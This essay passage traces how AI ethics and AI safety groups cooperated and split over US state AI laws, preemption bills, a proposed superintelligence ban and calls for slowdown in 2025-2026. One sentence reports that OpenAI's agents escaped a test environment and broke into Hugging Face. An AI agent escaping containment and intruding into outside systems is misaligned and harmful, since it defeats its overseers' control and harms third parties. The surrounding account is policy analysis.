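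Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz and proposed an amendment to remove the ban. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the amendment, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. "We can't just run over good state consumer protection laws," Cantwell said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

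The two camps deserve only a little of the credit for defeating the ban on state AI rules. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' rules and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had also objected, as Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, later pointed out, and the ban threatened their own powers. The size of the vote probably also exaggerates the opposition, since senators had little to gain by defending the ban once Blackburn's deal had collapsed.

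Civil rights groups also made their case without safety groups. The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, sent the Senate a separate letter with more than 50 signatures. It pointed out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition systems were Black. The concern goes back to the kind of error that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in 2018.

### The defence bill letter

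That autumn, supporters of a ban tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The campaign group Demand Progress organised a letter opposing the ban, dated 19 November. More than 250 organisations signed, according to the group's *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

DAIR (Timnit Gebru's institute), Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). So did Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. The Alphabet Workers Union, which had protested when Google locked Margaret Mitchell out of her account in 2021, also signed.

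The signatories listed harms that either camp could recognise, including biased medical decisions, chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, and sexual deepfakes of women and girls. They warned that unaccountable AI could raise rents, or help someone attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. Together they argued that a ban would leave a company unaccountable even if it deliberately designed a harmful system.

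The letter's signatories did not mention machines escaping human control, and they did not ask anyone to build smaller models or build them more slowly. They also left out electricity, even though the groups that signed included Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and two local groups fighting particular data centres, No Landover Data Center and Stop the Data Center Pine Island MN. The letter shows that data centre campaigners, ethics institutes and safety groups could all defend state laws, but not that safety groups had joined the campaigns against data centres.

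Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI were also on the list, but most of the names were unions, parents' groups, consumer organisations and civil rights groups. Demand Progress, which belonged to neither research community, organised the alliance. Joining an alliance of this kind requires much less than the joint statement safety researchers could have written in 2021, because nobody had to agree on a text with a former opponent.

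### Attempts to override state laws in 2026

Congress did not enact the ban, so President Trump tried to achieve something similar by executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

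The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the November letter, opposed each of these moves, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. None of the moves had become a federal statute by the end of November 2026.

The coalition could not protect every state law. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and Colorado replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but a letter to Congress could not have stopped them.

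A House bill will test the alliance harder. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies and people who use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

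The bill could therefore divide the groups that signed the November letter. An organisation concerned with housing might accept it, because a state could still punish a landlord who used a biased program to choose tenants. An organisation concerned with catastrophic risk would lose state audits of the companies building the most powerful models, and would have to decide whether the federal rules were a fair exchange. But ethics researchers need rules for developers too. Only the companies that sold face analysis programs in 2018 knew which photographs they had used for training, and a rule for their customers would not have made them disclose this.

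In November, Trahan proposed a change that could keep the groups together. Her "floor preemption" would let a state keep any law that protected people more than the federal one. Deciding which law was more protective could still be hard, because a state law might be stronger on discrimination but weaker on dangerous capabilities. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill.

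### From a ban on superintelligence to the Pro-Human Declaration

Some safety groups wanted much more than state laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, signed it but did not regard the proposal as a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", since companies would only have to show that their technology was safe.

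The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They varied widely in politics and religion. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, alongside Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. None of the four people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is on Hardin's list of prominent supporters. The AI safety community, which had once avoided party politics, was now recruiting from both parties but had not won over its best-known critics in AI ethics.

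A second document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, drew in more of them. It has 34 principles under five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI signed for the safety side, as did Russell, Bengio and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

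Meredith Whittaker, from the ethics camp, signed a text that would ban superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, although she had earlier called existential risk a "ghost story". She may still have thought the danger imaginary and signed because she agreed with the rest of the text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law, TechEquity and Public Citizen, which mostly campaign on people's rights and present harms, also signed.

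Each side could find its own demands in the text. Signatories concerned about loss of control got an off-switch for powerful systems and a rule against designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Signatories concerned about accountability got legal liability for developers, labels on synthetic material, people's right to remove their data from training sets, and a guarantee that someone can find out why a system caused harm. "Capability honesty", which requires companies to describe accurately what their systems can and can't do, suits both. Critics of hype could use it against exaggerated advertising, and safety researchers against companies that hide dangerous abilities.

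None of the 34 principles mentions racial or gender bias, the electricity that AI consumes, or the treatment of the people who label training data, all subjects that mattered a great deal to Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. Bannon and Public Citizen disagree more sharply about these subjects than about child protection, so leaving them out probably made the coalition easier to assemble. It also gave ethics researchers less reason to join.

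The lists of signatories show how the alliance works and where it stops.

| Organisation | Letter to the Senate, June 2025 | Letter to Congress, November 2025 | Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | no | yes | no |
| AI Now Institute | no | yes | no |
| Data & Society | yes | yes | no |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Encode | yes | yes | yes |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | no | yes | yes |
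| Future of Life Institute | yes | no | yes |
| PauseAI | no | no | yes |

More than 20 organisations signed both the November letter and the declaration, if a group's education or campaigning arm counts as the same group. Most are consumer, parents' or labour organisations. The three ethics research institutes signed the November letter but not the declaration, and DAIR and the Future of Life Institute never appear on the same list. The three institutes' absence from the declaration is unlikely to be an accident, because it is the only document with a superintelligence ban, though an organisation may also miss a letter because nobody asked it or it missed the deadline.

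The declaration's organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Of those polled, 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI, 72% thought companies should be legally responsible for harm, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone had proved it safe. The organisers had an interest in the result, and people often agree with a prohibition that requires nothing of them. Still, the ethics side's demand for liability was at least as popular as the safety side's ban, though neither has become federal law.

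### The 2021 paper's authors and the calls for a slowdown

By 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying that slower progress might be better. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

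In July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI development. Its first 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all worked at companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors.

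The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no company thought it could risk stopping alone, the problem Katja Grace had modelled in 2022.

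Bender rejects the reasoning behind these appeals. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture at her university on 10 February, Bender (2026) called AI a marketing term that has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She said her audience heard so much about AI because of enormous investment, not because the technology had advanced. She did not discuss a pause or a slowdown.

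She recommended instead that people object to the environmental damage, stolen data and exploited labour behind AI products, and that teachers and scholars decline to use them in their work. She argued that each refusal makes the next one easier. If enough people refused, this would also slow the industry, since companies that lose customers have less money for larger models. But people have to be free to refuse, and an employee whose manager has adopted a chatbot may not be. An international agreement could limit training runs without customers having to do anything, though it would not restrict existing products.

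Her other statements that year were more direct. In May she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, criticises the industry's promises and, according to the podcast Voices of VR, presents AI as automation that concentrates power.

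Bender and Hanna are no gentler with politicians on the left. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, they discussed a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The episode's description calls the panel the latest stop on "Bernie's descent into doomerism".

Bender's complaint about unsubstantiated claims was reasonable as a criticism of advertising, but it soon became harder to defend as a general account. In July, two months after the BBC article, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, Margaret Mitchell's employer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of its work on advanced models. So at least one warning described a real danger, and at least one company had taken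 action. Bender's suspicion fits the employees' appeal better, because signing it did not require anyone to stop any work.

Gebru's position is closer to a slowdown. She doubts the need for the new AI data centres and, with Émile Torres, has recommended building systems for well-defined tasks. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) was part of a series that AI Now helped to publish before that February's AI summit in India, to draw attention to the limits of the current debate about AI. A government that followed her advice would build far fewer of the systems that safety researchers fear. But her reasons are waste, exploitation and corporate power, and her institute signed the letter defending state laws but not the declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence.

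Mitchell has come closest to asking for a limit on what companies may build. Time's *Margaret Mitchell*, a 2023 profile, placed her in a third camp, neither utopian nor dystopian, whose members thought that AI was less powerful than claimed and that talk of the end of the world helped the companies promoting it. But PrometheusRoot, a directory of people in AI, lists a 2025 podcast interview with her under the title "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should NOT be Developed", which is close to the declaration's rule against systems that act beyond human control. The two views are compatible, since an unsupervised system can do damage without being very capable.

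Axios reported in September that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules for AI and regards a slowdown as a threat in itself. The view from the Treasury was: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is discouraging for the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although they asked for the means to slow down, not a pause. The resistance to binding rules is also an obstacle for Bender and Gebru, who called in 2023 for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data.

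### A conference for both fields

The letters brought together campaigners, most of whom do no research on AI. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying to bring the researchers together as well. It held its second conference in 2026, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-established scientific society, published the papers. AI safety, which had no conference of its own in 2021, now shares this one, at least in name, with AI ethics.

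Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship was among the papers. They described the association as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment" and called the separation between the fields its defining challenge. They suggested starting with subjects the two fields already share under different names. Ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both want to know why a model behaves as it does. Accountability and scalable oversight both aim to keep people in charge of systems they can't check in every detail.

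The pairs are useful but inexact. An ethics researcher who asks for accountability wants to know which company will compensate the person harmed. A safety researcher working on scalable oversight wants a method of checking work that is too long or difficult for a person to check alone. A laboratory could perfect such a method and still refuse to compensate anyone. A conference is a good place to discover this difference if both groups attend, but one paper cannot show how evenly the programme drew on the two fields.

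Roytburg and Miller's paper shows how easily people who want unity can overlook a disagreement. Roytburg and Miller cite the "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium and the founding of DAIR and Safe Superintelligence as evidence that both communities oppose unrestrained AI development. But DAIR published the AI ethics community's best-known reply to the moratorium letter. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was set up to build the kind of machine that Gebru thinks nobody should try to build.
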